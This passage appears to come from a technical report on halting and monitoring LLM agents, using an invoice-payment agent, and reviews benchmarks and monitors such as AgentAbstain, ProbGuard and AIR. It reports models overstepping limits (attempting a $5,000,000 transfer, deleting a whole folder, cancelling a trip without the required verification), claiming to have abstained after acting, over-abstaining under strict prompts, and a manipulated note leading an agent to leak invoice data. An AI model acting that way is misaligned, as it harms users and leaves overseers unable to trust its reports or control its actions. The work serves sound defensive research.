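To hold an action back, the harness must therefore give the model a believable result for something that hasn't happened. This is easy for a draft record, because the harness can show the new details whenever the agent looks up the supplier. It may be impossible for actions that need an outside system. For example, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker note in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should never have sent it. A bank's confirmation of a payment is similar.

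The 2005 paper also covers programs that never end, where holding back actions can fail in another way. Suppose a policy requires a program to close every resource it opens, and the program always opens the next resource before closing the last. The program obeys the policy because it eventually closes each resource, but some resource is always open. A monitor that waits until everything is closed would hold back every action forever. An invoice agent that always starts one invoice before finishing another would cause the same problem. If the invoices don't affect one another, the harness can avoid the problem by treating each as a separate transaction.

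### Why silence does not prove that an agent has stopped

Schneider's storage processors treat a missing write as a sign of failure. This works because his design assumes every request from a healthy processor arrives within a fixed time and the processors' clocks agree closely. In an asynchronous network, messages can take any length of time, so a missing message may still be on its way.

Suppose a watcher declares an agent stopped after 30 seconds without a message. The agent may have crashed, or it may be working normally while the network delays its messages by 40 seconds. The watcher receives nothing for 30 seconds either way, so it must declare the agent stopped in both cases. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem because the delay could be longer too, and a watcher that never declares an agent stopped will miss the crash.

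Schneider warns that if clocks aren't synchronised, two processors may disagree about whether a third has halted, which can be disastrous if it hasn't. For example, if the watcher mistakes a slow invoice agent for a halted one and starts a replacement, the original may resume and both will work through the same queue.

Many systems use heartbeats, short messages that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Missing heartbeats suggest a halt but don't prove one. Heartbeats may also continue during a failure, because the program that sends them can run correctly while the model pays the wrong accounts.

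Expiring permissions, often called leases, remove the need to know whether a silent agent is still running. The agent may send payments only while it holds a current permission, which a supervising program renews as long as all is well. If the two lose contact, the renewals stop arriving and the permission expires. Unlike a stop command, this works even when no message can reach the agent.

Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds and the supervisor renews it every 15 seconds. Losing two renewals in a row would not halt the agent. If the clocks of the supervisor and the payment service never differ by more than 2 seconds, the service will accept no more payments once 62 seconds have passed since the supervisor issued its last permission. At one payment every ten seconds, the agent could still send about six payments in that time. A 10-second permission would reduce this to about one, but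 brief network problems would then halt the agent more often.

The payment service has to check the permission when it executes the payment. If only the agent checks, it might send a request one second before the permission expires, and the network might hold the request for five minutes. The payment would then go through after the supervisor had concluded that payments had stopped. Even with this check, an expiry can't recall a payment that the bank has already accepted.

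Under this arrangement, if the supervisor crashes, every agent that depends on it stops. Failing closed like this would be dangerous for an agent that has to keep something running.

### The halt step by step

Ending the model's loop leaves much of an agent's work unaffected. Schneider's result assumes that the monitor can prevent all further actions, which takes several steps for an agent. The sequence below is based on design reasoning, not experiments.

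1. *Refuse new tool calls.* The harness records the stop in storage that the agent can't change and rejects every further call, including calls that would start another agent. If this step came later, the agent could create new work while the harness was clearing up the old.

2. *Withdraw credentials.* The harness can refuse only the calls that pass through it. A script that the agent started an hour ago may hold a copy of the bank key and contact the bank directly, so the bank and the database must stop accepting the agent's keys. The harness needs keys of its own, because it still has to read the list of transfers and restore any overwritten bank details.

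3. *Cancel queued work.* A payment scheduled for tomorrow morning needs neither the agent nor its keys, since the bank has already accepted the order. The harness has to cancel it at the bank and list what it cancelled, so that staff can pay the genuine invoices by hand.

4. *Stop child agents.* The agent may have given part of the queue to other agents, which may have started more. The harness should register each one when it starts. If a child's permission also depends on its parent's, a child missing from the register will still lose the power to pay when the permission expires.

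5. *Check that activity has ceased.* The harness waits until every permission has expired and then looks at the bank's transfers and the database's log of changes. The agent's own report is no substitute. If new entries keep appearing, something is still running outside the harness's control, and the alert should include this.

6. *Hold the stop until a person releases it.* Many systems restart a crashed program automatically, and a restarted invoice agent would simply return to its queue. The harness must therefore read the stop record before it starts anything. On release, it can issue permissions with a higher number and have the payment service reject lower ones, so that a delayed request from before the halt can't take effect afterwards.

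After a halt, Schneider's processors run diagnostics, and those that pass return to service without human involvement. This makes sense for hardware, where tests can find a broken part. But an agent that halted because of a forged invoice could pass every test of its software and then read the same invoice again.

### The payment with an unknown outcome

A halt may catch a payment in progress, when the request has left and no reply has come back. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes such cases formally. Let *h* be the history in which the payment went through and *h*′ the one in which it didn't. The agent's interface to the bank, Γ, shows a timeout in both cases, but the safe next steps have nothing in common:

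Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h*′) and *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h*′) = ∅

*A*(*h*) is the set of actions that are safe after history *h*. After *h*, the agent can safely record the payment, but after *h*′ it should send the payment again. A better model might guess more accurately, but no model can guarantee the right choice, because the available information doesn't distinguish *h* from *h*′. A watcher that can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one has the same problem.

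Wang proposes two remedies. The interface can reveal which history occurred, for example by letting the harness look up the payment at the bank. Or it can make the same action safe in both histories, as an idempotency key does. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The harness attaches a unique key to the payment request, and the bank stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no more money.

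The key protects the company only under certain conditions:

- It must belong to the intended payment, not to the attempt. If the model makes up a new key for each retry, the bank will treat each retry as a new payment.
- The harness must save the key before it sends the request. Otherwise a crash could erase the key and leave the payment.
- The bank must record the key and the payment together, so that a failure between the two can't leave one without the other.
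- The bank must still have the key when the retry arrives. If it deletes keys after 24 hours, a retry on Monday of a payment sent on Friday could pay the supplier twice.

Wang tested such remedies with language models from three families on six kinds of task, changing the interface while keeping the task, the injected failure and the model the same. Interfaces that handled outside effects explicitly, through measures such as safe retries, reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe commits by 50.0 points. Checking the final state reduced false reports of the outcome by 27.8 points, although this benefit depended heavily on the model. Because Wang injected the failures, the figures measure how much the interface helps after a failure, not how often real payment systems lose a reply.

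An idempotency key doesn't make a retry safe if the payment was wrong. Suppose the agent tries to send money to a forger's account, the request times out, and a monitor then detects the forgery. If the original request never reached the bank, a retry with the same key would complete the fraud. After a critical failure, the harness should check whether the payment went through and leave any retry to a person.

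If the wrong payment did go through, the remaining option is a compensating action, which makes up for an earlier action without erasing it. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) developed this idea for long database transactions that delayed shorter ones. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, and other transactions can run between them. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

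The invoice agent's saga might mark the invoice as in progress, update the supplier's bank details, send the payment and mark the invoice as paid. If the saga fails after the payment, the compensating actions run in reverse order. The company asks for the money back, then the harness restores the old bank details and removes the in-progress mark from the invoice.

The company controls its own database but not the recipient of the money, so the first of these compensations is the least certain. The agent should therefore take the step that is hardest to compensate as late as possible, after every check that could still fail.

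After a timeout, the harness has to find out whether the payment went through before reversing it, because the company shouldn't ask a supplier to return money that never arrived. Compensating actions can also time out, so they need their own idempotency keys.

### When stopping midway is worse than finishing

Ligatti and colleagues give an example in which terminating a program causes a policy violation. The program acquires a resource, uses it and releases it, and a new policy allows only one use. If a monitor can only terminate the program, stopping it at the second use leaves the resource unreleased, which also breaks the policy. A monitor that can insert actions releases the resource before stopping the program. Restoring a supplier's old bank details as part of a halt is similar because the harness adds an action the agent never requested.

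Suppose the invoice agent locks a supplier's record while it sends a payment, so that nobody else pays the same invoice, and unlocks it afterwards. If the payee check crashes after the payment and the harness halts the agent at once, the record stays locked and staff can't pay the supplier's other invoices.

Let *W* be the harm from leaving the work half done, *q* the probability that the remaining steps cause damage, and *D*ᵣ the amount of that damage. Finishing first is better when

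*q* × *D*ᵣ < *W*

If the supplier holds back a delivery, *W* might be $500. Unlocking the record might have a 1% chance of causing $200 of damage, or $2 on average, so the harness should unlock the record and then halt. At a payee mismatch, the remaining step is the payment. If making it has a 5% chance of losing $20,000, finishing costs $1,000 on average, so the agent should stop immediately even if the delivery is late.

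Whether the lock is useful also depends on the reason for the halt. If the monitor flagged the supplier's details as possibly forged, the lock should stay in place until a person has checked them.

Sometimes undoing a partial change is better than either stopping or finishing. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's account number with one call and the bank code with another. A halt between the two calls leaves a mix of old and new details that may match a stranger's account or no account at all. Finishing would save new details that may be forged, while restoring the old pair returns the record to a state somebody had verified. If the database can change both values in a single operation, the agent can't stop between the two changes.

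Workflow designers should therefore mark in advance where the agent can safely stop, and list the steps from every other point to the nearest safe one. The harness should carry out these steps itself, because the model may be the part that has failed. Some systems have no safe stopping point for long stretches, as with the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance computers shut down in flight.

The list also needs a limit on the number of steps, because otherwise "finish the current invoice first" could let a faulty agent run indefinitely. Such a limit is a safety property that the harness can enforce. If the harness reaches the limit before the safe point, it should stop there and include the unfinished steps in the alert so a person can complete or reverse them.

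## Controlled experiments: agents that stop themselves and monitors that stop them

Halting an agent from outside takes work on the harness, the bank and the database. A company could avoid much of that work if it could trust the model to stop itself whenever something was wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 17 language models available in May 2026 do this.

### A test that always acting and always refusing both fail

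The test has 263 pairs of tasks, set in 42 simulated environments. Each pair has a should-act task, in which everything is in order, and a should-abstain task, which differs in a single element of the instruction, the tools or the stored data, so that the agent ought to refuse or ask a question. For the invoice agent, the should-act task might involve an invoice whose account number matches the supplier record, and the should-abstain task might involve the same invoice with a different account number.

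An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. Suppose an agent ignores the content of its tasks and acts with probability *p*. It passes a pair with probability

*p*(1 − *p*)

This is zero for an agent that always acts (*p* = 1) or always refuses (*p* = 0), and it peaks at 25% for an agent that chooses between the two at random with equal probability (*p* = 0.5). To score higher, an agent must tell the two kinds of task apart.

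To score each task, a program searches the log for commit actions, and a language model, GPT-5.4, judges whether the agent's closing message amounts to a refusal or a question. About half of the tasks only ask for a report and involve no commit action, so GPT-5.4 alone scores them. An agent that stops without explaining itself fails the task.

Software generated the environments and tasks. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94 and 98 of them as well designed, so a few of the failures may be due to flaws in the test.

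Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. GPT-4o passed the fewest, at 33.0%, and the mean was 45.7%. The other models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, and models that anyone can download: DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

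Nearly all the models erred towards acting. On average they handled 80.6% of the should-act tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the should-abstain tasks. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7% correct on should-act tasks and 43.6% on should-abstain tasks. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

A model that completed the should-act task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the other task (the average correlation was −0.10). Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more reliably than their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks and abstained less reliably. A company therefore can't assume that upgrading the model will make its agent more careful.

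### Which problems make models stop

Scores varied a good deal with the reason for stopping. The table gives the mean share of pairs passed across the 17 models, calculated from Liu and colleagues' scores for each model. The invoice examples are illustrations and were not part of the test.

| Reason to abstain | Invoice example | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| A required tool is missing | Company policy demands a payee check, but the agent has no tool for it | 67% |
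| A tool fails during the task | The payee check returns a server error | 56% |
| A risk emerges during the task | The supplier's file contains a notice of a legal dispute | 55% |
| The instruction lacks a detail | "Pay the supplier", with no supplier named | 51% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | "Pay Smith", when two suppliers have that name | 39% |
| The action has high stakes | An order to pay out the whole balance | 36% |
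| The instruction contradicts itself | "Pay the full amount and pay only half of it" | 33% |
| Sources disagree | The invoice and the supplier record give different account numbers | 28% |

The models scored lowest on conflicting evidence, the problem that matters most for the invoice agent. Even the best model on this problem, Opus 4.7, passed only 40% of the pairs. The models could usually do the work when the sources agreed, but they failed because they also did it when the sources disagreed. They did better with missing and broken tools, perhaps because a server error is explicit, while a model notices a mismatch only if it compares two numbers.

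Reversibility made little difference to how often the models abstained correctly, though it should weigh heavily in any decision to halt. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that called for a change to the environment and 61.8% of those that only called for a report. The harness therefore can't rely on the model to be more careful with payments than with lookups.

In the case studies, three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) tried to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal bank account when told to. The transfer failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.33. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed an instruction that began with archiving one file and ended with deleting everything in the folder, including the archive it had just made.

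### Silent stops and false claims of restraint

In 59.9% of the should-abstain runs, the agent held back and told the user. In 19.7% it did neither and delivered what the user had asked for. In 17.8% it withheld the action without saying so, and in the remaining 2.6% (115 runs) it acted or delivered the report while claiming to have abstained.

The silent stops do no direct damage, but the user doesn't learn that anything is wrong. They were most common with Kimi K2.5, at 37.6% of its should-abstain runs. The false claims are rarer but worse. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. On tasks with commit actions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ended about one in ten should-abstain runs this way.

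A harness could catch many of these mixed outcomes by comparing the log with the agent's closing message. It could alert a person if the log shows that the agent never sent the payment and the message doesn't explain why, or if the agent says it refused but the log contains a payment. When Liu and colleagues counted silent stops as successes, the best score rose from 59.4% to 74.7%, which gives a rough idea of what an automatic alert could add. In the 19.7% of runs where the agent went ahead and reported success, the log and message match, so only a check on the action itself could catch the failure.

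### Warnings that reached the model and didn't stop it

For the three kinds of problem that only emerge during the task, Liu and colleagues identified when the warning first appeared in a tool's output in each run. Of the 1,637 runs in which the agent should have abstained, 62.6% ended in a correct abstention. In another 27.6%, which made up 74% of the failures, the warning appeared and the agent proceeded anyway. The agent never came across the warning in 8.6% of runs, and in 1.2% it acted before the warning could have appeared.

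Liu and colleagues conclude that these are mostly failures of compliance, not awareness. That may be too strong, since a model can have a warning in its prompt and not recognise it. In one task, location data placed a pedestrian at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the models in that case study flagged the discrepancy. Gemini 3 Flash ran a verification tool that compared only the times, and reported that everything matched. Similarly, an invoice agent might have two different account numbers in its prompt and never compare them.

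Other cases fit their conclusion better. One task told the agent not to cancel a trip unless a verification tool confirmed the traveller's identity, but the tool returned only server errors. GPT-5 called the tool four times and refused to cancel, while GPT-5.5 called it five times and cancelled anyway. Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It looked up the traveller's account instead, treated that as enough verification, and cancelled.

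A fixed rule in the harness that blocks every cancellation until the verification tool reports success would have stopped all the wrongful ones, whether the model had missed the problem or found a way around it.

### What prompting for restraint changes

A simple remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Liu and colleagues added a strict paragraph to the standing instructions of three models, telling them to check each request for ambiguity and contradictions, to be cautious with irreversible actions, and to refuse or ask if any check failed.

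The effect depended on how cautious the model already was. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.1% of pairs to 62.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 36.9% to 58.2%. Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it needlessly abstained on 40.7% of the should-act tasks, up from 18.8%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, helps to explain the difference. Let *h* be the share of should-abstain tasks on which the model abstains, and *f* the share of should-act tasks on which it abstains. Then

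*d*′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*) and *c* = −½ [z(*h*) + z(*f*)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. *d*′ measures how well the model separates the two kinds of task. *c* measures how much evidence it needs before it abstains, and a positive value means a bias towards acting.

The strict paragraph moved Opus 4.7's *c* from 0.01 to −0.65 but left its *d*′ almost unchanged, at 1.73 and 1.77, so the model abstained more often without getting better at distinguishing when it should. For Gemini 3 Flash, *c* fell from 0.85 to 0.24 and *d*′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90. But Liu and colleagues wrote the paragraph with the test's list of problems in mind, so part of that gain may not carry over to unlisted problems. A single mild sentence, of the kind a company might write without knowing the test, raised Gemini 3 Flash to 55.6%.

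Results also varied between runs and between harnesses. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times, its outcomes differed on 16.2% of the tasks where it should have abstained, so an agent that refuses a forged invoice in testing may still pay it in use. Opus 4.7 abstained correctly on 79.0% of tasks in Anthropic's own harness and 92.2% in OpenClaw, where it also completed fewer of the tasks it should have done.

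Liu and colleagues compare their approach with two others developed for the same problem at about the same time. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) adapted existing tests of web, command-line and question-answering tasks so that some tasks became impossible, and measured whether and how quickly agents stopped. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that agents become biased towards compliance when evaluators score only completed tasks. It proposes a checkpoint that blocks a tool call if the instruction is incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks the authority to act. A blocked call leads to a clarifying question, a limited verification or a handoff. The paper evaluates this approach on 144 scenarios.

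### Monitors that follow rules and monitors that forecast

None of the 17 models stops reliably enough to guard a payment, so something outside the model has to guard it. The simplest monitors follow a list of rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026) provides developers with a small language for writing these rules and checks the agent's plans and tool calls against them at runtime. A rule for invoices might block any payment to an account that differs from the one in the supplier record.

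*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses of this approach. Developers need detailed knowledge of each task to write the rules, and a rule reacts only when a violation has happened or is about to. The second weakness is serious for a car, which needs time to brake. It matters less for the invoice agent, because the harness can refuse a payment at the last moment, before any money leaves the account.

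ProbGuard tries to give earlier warning by forecasting violations. Developers choose a few yes-or-no facts about the agent's situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often each state followed each other state in recorded runs, and the counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability *P*<sub>safe</sub> that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and it intervenes when

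*P*<sub>safe</sub> < *θ*

where *θ* is a threshold set by the operator.

Suppose that in recorded runs the invoice agent was in the state "bank details changed but unconfirmed" 100 times. The next step was a confirmation by staff 70 times and a payment to the new account 10 times, and 20 times nothing changed. If *x* is the probability that the agent eventually pays the unconfirmed account, and a confirmation ends the danger, then

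*x* = 0.10 + 0.20*x*

so *x* is 12.5% and *P*<sub>safe</sub> is 87.5%. A monitor with *θ* = 0.9 would intervene, and one with *θ* = 0.7 would not.

The threshold *θ* serves the same purpose as the halting threshold *H*/*D*. The company would have to set *θ* to 0.995 to match the 0.5% calculated earlier for a $100 halt and a $20,000 fraud, but Wang and colleagues tested no value above 0.9.

It is doubtful whether the forecasts could support such a strict setting. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 recorded runs. An event with a probability of 0.5% per run has about an 86% chance of never occurring in 30 runs. To avoid treating unseen events as impossible, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every permitted transition:

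estimated probability = (*n*<sub>ij</sub> + 1) / (*n*<sub>i</sub> + *k*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *n*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times state *j* followed state *i*, *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of recorded steps out of state *i*, and *k*<sub>i</sub> is the number of states that can follow it. If the agent left a state 30 times and never moved to the dangerous one of the three states that can follow, the estimated probability of that move is 1/33, or about 3%. That is six times the company's threshold, so the monitor would intervene every time the agent reached the original state, even if the true probability were close to zero.

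More data would help, but Wang and colleagues calculate that it would take between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the household forecasts are accurate to within 10 percentage points. Even an error of that size is far too large for a threshold of 0.5%. The chain also does not track how the agent reached its current state, unless the developers included that in the yes-or-no facts. For example, it would not detect a series of small overpayments without a fact such as "total overpaid is above $500".

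The experiments with a driving simulator show that a strict threshold can cause many false alarms. The monitor worked in the same way, although the software being tested was not a language model. At *θ* = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms in the safe runs and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. At *θ* = 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but raised a false alarm in every safe run.

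ProbGuard adds little delay because it calculates the probabilities in advance. A check in the household tests took less than 50 milliseconds, much less than a language model needs to choose an action. Wang and colleagues also report that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec because it stopped doomed runs sooner, but they give no figures comparing the two on safety.

### AIR: responding after an incident

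A monitor can also respond to an incident after it happens, as security teams do after a break-in. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that guides an agent through such a response.

A developer writes each rule in three parts. The trigger is a tool, and the rule becomes active whenever the agent has used it. The check describes in ordinary language what counts as an incident. The remedy lists what to do about it. A rule for the invoice agent might have the payment tool as its trigger, "money has gone to an account that does not match the supplier record" as its check, and "ask the bank to cancel the transfer, then freeze the supplier's record" as its remedy.

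After each step, AIR has the agent inspect its surroundings and decide whether the check describes what just happened. If so, the agent carries out the remedy with its own tools, and AIR ends the task. The agent then writes a new rule describing the kind of plan that led to the incident. From then on, AIR compares every plan with this rule before the agent acts and blocks the ones that match.

AIR does well on its own tests, all of which used GPT-5. With hand-written rules, it detected 542 of 567 incidents caused by a coding agent, all 143 caused by a simulated household robot, and 44 of 47 caused by an agent operating a web browser. The robot contained and repaired 134 of its incidents, and the browser agent did so for 43. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 harmless household tasks or 35 harmless browser tasks. But zero false alarms in 50 tasks is still compatible with a true rate of up to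 about 6%, and the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 harmless tasks.

The detection rates also apply to foreseen incidents, because Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the risk descriptions in the test collections. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from a few examples, detection fell to 84.6% for the coding agent and 88.6% for the browser agent. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that missed other dangerous objects, and some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

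In one of two ablations, Xiao and colleagues removed the written remedy, so the agent had to work out its own response to each incident. Successful repairs fell from 92.3% to 81.0% for the robot and from 97.7% to 76.6% for the browser agent, and the response took about 30% longer. This favours planning the route to a safe state in advance over leaving the model to improvise one.

The other ablation tested the rules against recurrence. Xiao and colleagues ran the same tasks three times and let AIR keep the rules it had written in earlier rounds. In 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. In 100 household tasks, they fell from 67 to 5 to 2. Because the tasks were the same each time, the result is stronger evidence that the rules prevent repeats than that they prevent new kinds of incident. This ablation also did not measure how many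 harmless plans the new rules blocked.

AIR is slower than ProbGuard. On harmless tasks it lengthened household runs from 27 to 40 seconds and browser runs from 65 to 91 seconds. An extra minute would hardly matter for invoices. The bigger problem is that AIR checks for an incident after the step, so a first payment to a forger would already have gone through, and the new rule would only protect against the next one.

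The biggest weakness is that the agent checks its own work, so whatever caused the mistake can also distort the check and the repair. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the system becomes less reliable on complex tasks, and suggest that the agent report its confidence so that a person can review the doubtful cases. They didn't test this, and it would miss cases where the agent is confident but wrong.

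Even so, asking the model a specific question may be better than relying on its general caution. In AgentAbstain, GPT-5 abstained correctly in 73% of the runs where the problem emerged during the task. Under AIR, the same model detected more than 90% of incidents when it was prompted after each relevant step to look for a particular kind. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with models often failing to look for problems they can recognise.

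AIR also isn't a complete failure-handling policy. It ends the current task but lets the agent start the next one without anyone's permission, so it doesn't halt the agent in the sense used here. It doesn't alert a person either. If the invoice agent paid a forger, asked the bank for the money back and wrote itself a new rule, the company might learn of the fraud only from its bank statement.

### Halting against giving the agent another try

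ProbGuard's household experiment informs the dispute between halting and recovering because it tests both with the same monitor. Wang and colleagues let the monitor either end the run or add to the prompt a warning that stated the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the forecast. After a warning, the agent could reconsider and continue. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, now dated model. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

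| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Completed runs lost for each unsafe run avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Halt at *θ* = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Halt at *θ* = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Halt at *θ* = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Halt at *θ* = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Warn at *θ* = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

Warning the agent sacrificed much less than halting for each unsafe run avoided, but it left 14.1% of runs unsafe, more than five times as many as halting at the same threshold. The warning is only text, so the model can ignore it, as models did with many of the warnings in AgentAbstain.

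Whether warning or halting is better depends on how much an unsafe run costs. Switching from warning to halting at *θ* = 0.9 prevents a further 11.5 unsafe runs in every 100 but loses 37.3 completed ones. Halting is therefore worthwhile if an unsafe run costs more than about 3.2 times as much as an unfinished task (37.3 divided by 11.5). If an unfinished invoice costs the company $600 in staff time and late deliveries, the break-even point is about $2,000. A $20,000 payment to a forger would cost far more than that, and a misfiled invoice far less. The ratio would differ for another agent, but the reasoning supports sorting failures by severity, retrying after minor ones and halting on critical ones.

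The unsafe runs in this experiment included leaving a simulated lit stove unattended, which would be critical in a real kitchen. AIR's household tests covered fires, explosions and electric shocks. In a simulation, however, the agent can switch off the stove and clean up afterwards, and the experimenters can count that as a recovery. In the coding tests, Xiao and colleagues treated the effects as irreversible in 18 of their 25 categories of incident, including posting sensitive files online or deleting them, and so recorded no repairs there. Those categories account for 445 of the 567 coding incidents, and a response that relies on repair can do little in such cases.

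A harness could also combine retrying with halting. It could block a suspicious payment, warn the model once, and halt if the model then proposed the same payment or tried to change the supplier's record. The money would stay in the account while the agent reconsidered. Wang and colleagues did not test this combination, but their 14.1% figure probably overstates its risk because the warning mode they tested doesn't block anything.

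### From the sandbox to a payment queue

Liu and colleagues set up every problem in the sandbox before the run began, and after that only the agent's own actions changed the environment. In a real company, a colleague might edit the supplier record between the agent's lookup and its payment. The simulated tools also always return the same output for the same input, which real tools don't always do. AgentAbstain leaves out text written to manipulate the model and risks that build up slowly over long tasks, although an invoice agent is likely to encounter both.

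The proportion of bad cases is also unrealistic. Half of the tasks in AgentAbstain call for abstention, whereas forged invoices are rare. If 5 invoices in 1,000 were forged and the invoice agent performed as Opus 4.7 did without the strict paragraph, it would stop at about 4 of the forgeries and at 187 (18.8%) of the 995 genuine invoices. Only about 2% of its stops would be justified.

By the cost rule, that is still acceptable if a stop costs $100, because stopping is then worthwhile when more than 0.5% of stops are justified. If each stop also causes $500 of harm through late payment, the threshold rises to 3%, and the agent would do more harm than good. The agent would probably make fewer needless stops in practice, because most real invoices are routine, whereas the should-act tasks in AgentAbstain closely resemble the should-abstain tasks they are paired with. But even with a tenth as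 many needless stops, staff would deal with about 19 false alarms for every 4 forgeries, and none of these experiments measured whether people would keep reading the alarms.

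## Studies of people: whether alerts are seen and acted on

After a monitor halts an agent, somebody has to learn of the halt, work out what went wrong and decide whether the agent may continue. A critical failure therefore needs both a halt and escalation to a person, because only a person can end the halt, though Partnership on AI describes the two as alternatives. Sending a message isn't enough, because it may go to a mailbox that nobody reads or to somebody who has already dismissed many false alarms.

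### What mandatory visibility requires

A failure has mandatory visibility if the harness alerts a named person, the agent cannot suppress the alert, the person must acknowledge it, it goes to a second person if they don't, and the agent stays halted until somebody makes a decision.

A shared mailbox doesn't meet the first condition, because everyone who reads it can assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. A system at the trading firm Knight Capital emailed warnings to a group of staff, and nobody acted on them.

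The harness should send the alert through a channel for which the agent has no credentials, to keep the agent from suppressing it. Otherwise, an invoice agent that can organize the accounts mailbox might move the alert out of the inbox.

A person who acknowledges an alert confirms that they have taken on the case, while a read receipt shows only that somebody opened the message. Someone can acknowledge an alert without deciding what to do, so the decision needs its own deadline.

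If nobody acknowledges the alert within, say, 15 minutes, the harness alerts a second person. If each has a 90% chance of responding in time, independently of the other, both will fail to respond in 1% of cases. But a public holiday or an email outage could affect both, so phoning somebody in another office helps more than emailing another member of the same team. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of five harnesses tested wait indefinitely for an answer. Waiting keeps the money safe, but the supplier could remain unpaid until somebody looks.

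The last condition means silence never counts as approval. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a running harness must never answer an approval request automatically, and a stop must withdraw every open request. Otherwise, somebody who taps "approve" on an hour-old request could release a payment after the agent has halted. The harness should also tell the model that nobody refused the request, because a process that is shutting down may return "cancel", which looks like a person's refusal.

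### What the message should contain

Most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even a short command can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. A prompt that contains only "Allow payment to account 8830?" has the same defect.

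An alert about a critical failure should contain:

- the harness's own reason for the halt
- the conflicting evidence, with the source and age of each item
- which actions have taken effect, which haven't, and which have an unknown outcome
- what is waiting, and when the delay will start to do harm
- the decision needed, and a way to check the facts without relying on the agent
- who will receive the alert next, and when
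- a link to the context snapshot
- the agent's explanation, labelled as unverified

The agent's explanation comes last because a model can attach a calm reason to a dangerous command or repeat a forger's story. For the payee mismatch, the alert could read:

> To: Priya Shah, accounts payable. Tuesday, 14:20.
>
> The payment agent has halted. Invoice 4417 from Hartwell Paper, for $20,000, gives an account ending in 8830. Our supplier record gives an account ending in 2214, which Tom Lee confirmed with the supplier on 3 March.
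>
> The agent has not paid this invoice or changed the supplier record. It made 12 payments earlier today, and the bank has confirmed all of them.
>
> No payments will go out until you decide. There are 38 invoices waiting, and the first is due on Thursday.
>
> Please call Hartwell Paper on the number in the supplier record, not the number on the invoice. Then either keep the agent halted, reject the invoice and restart, or confirm the new account and restart.
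>
> If you do not acknowledge this alert by 14:35, Daniel Reyes will receive it.
>
> Context snapshot: [link]
>
> Agent's explanation (unverified): "The supplier appears to have changed banks."

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests such details affect what people approve. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A manipulated note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the report contains.

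Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
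| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

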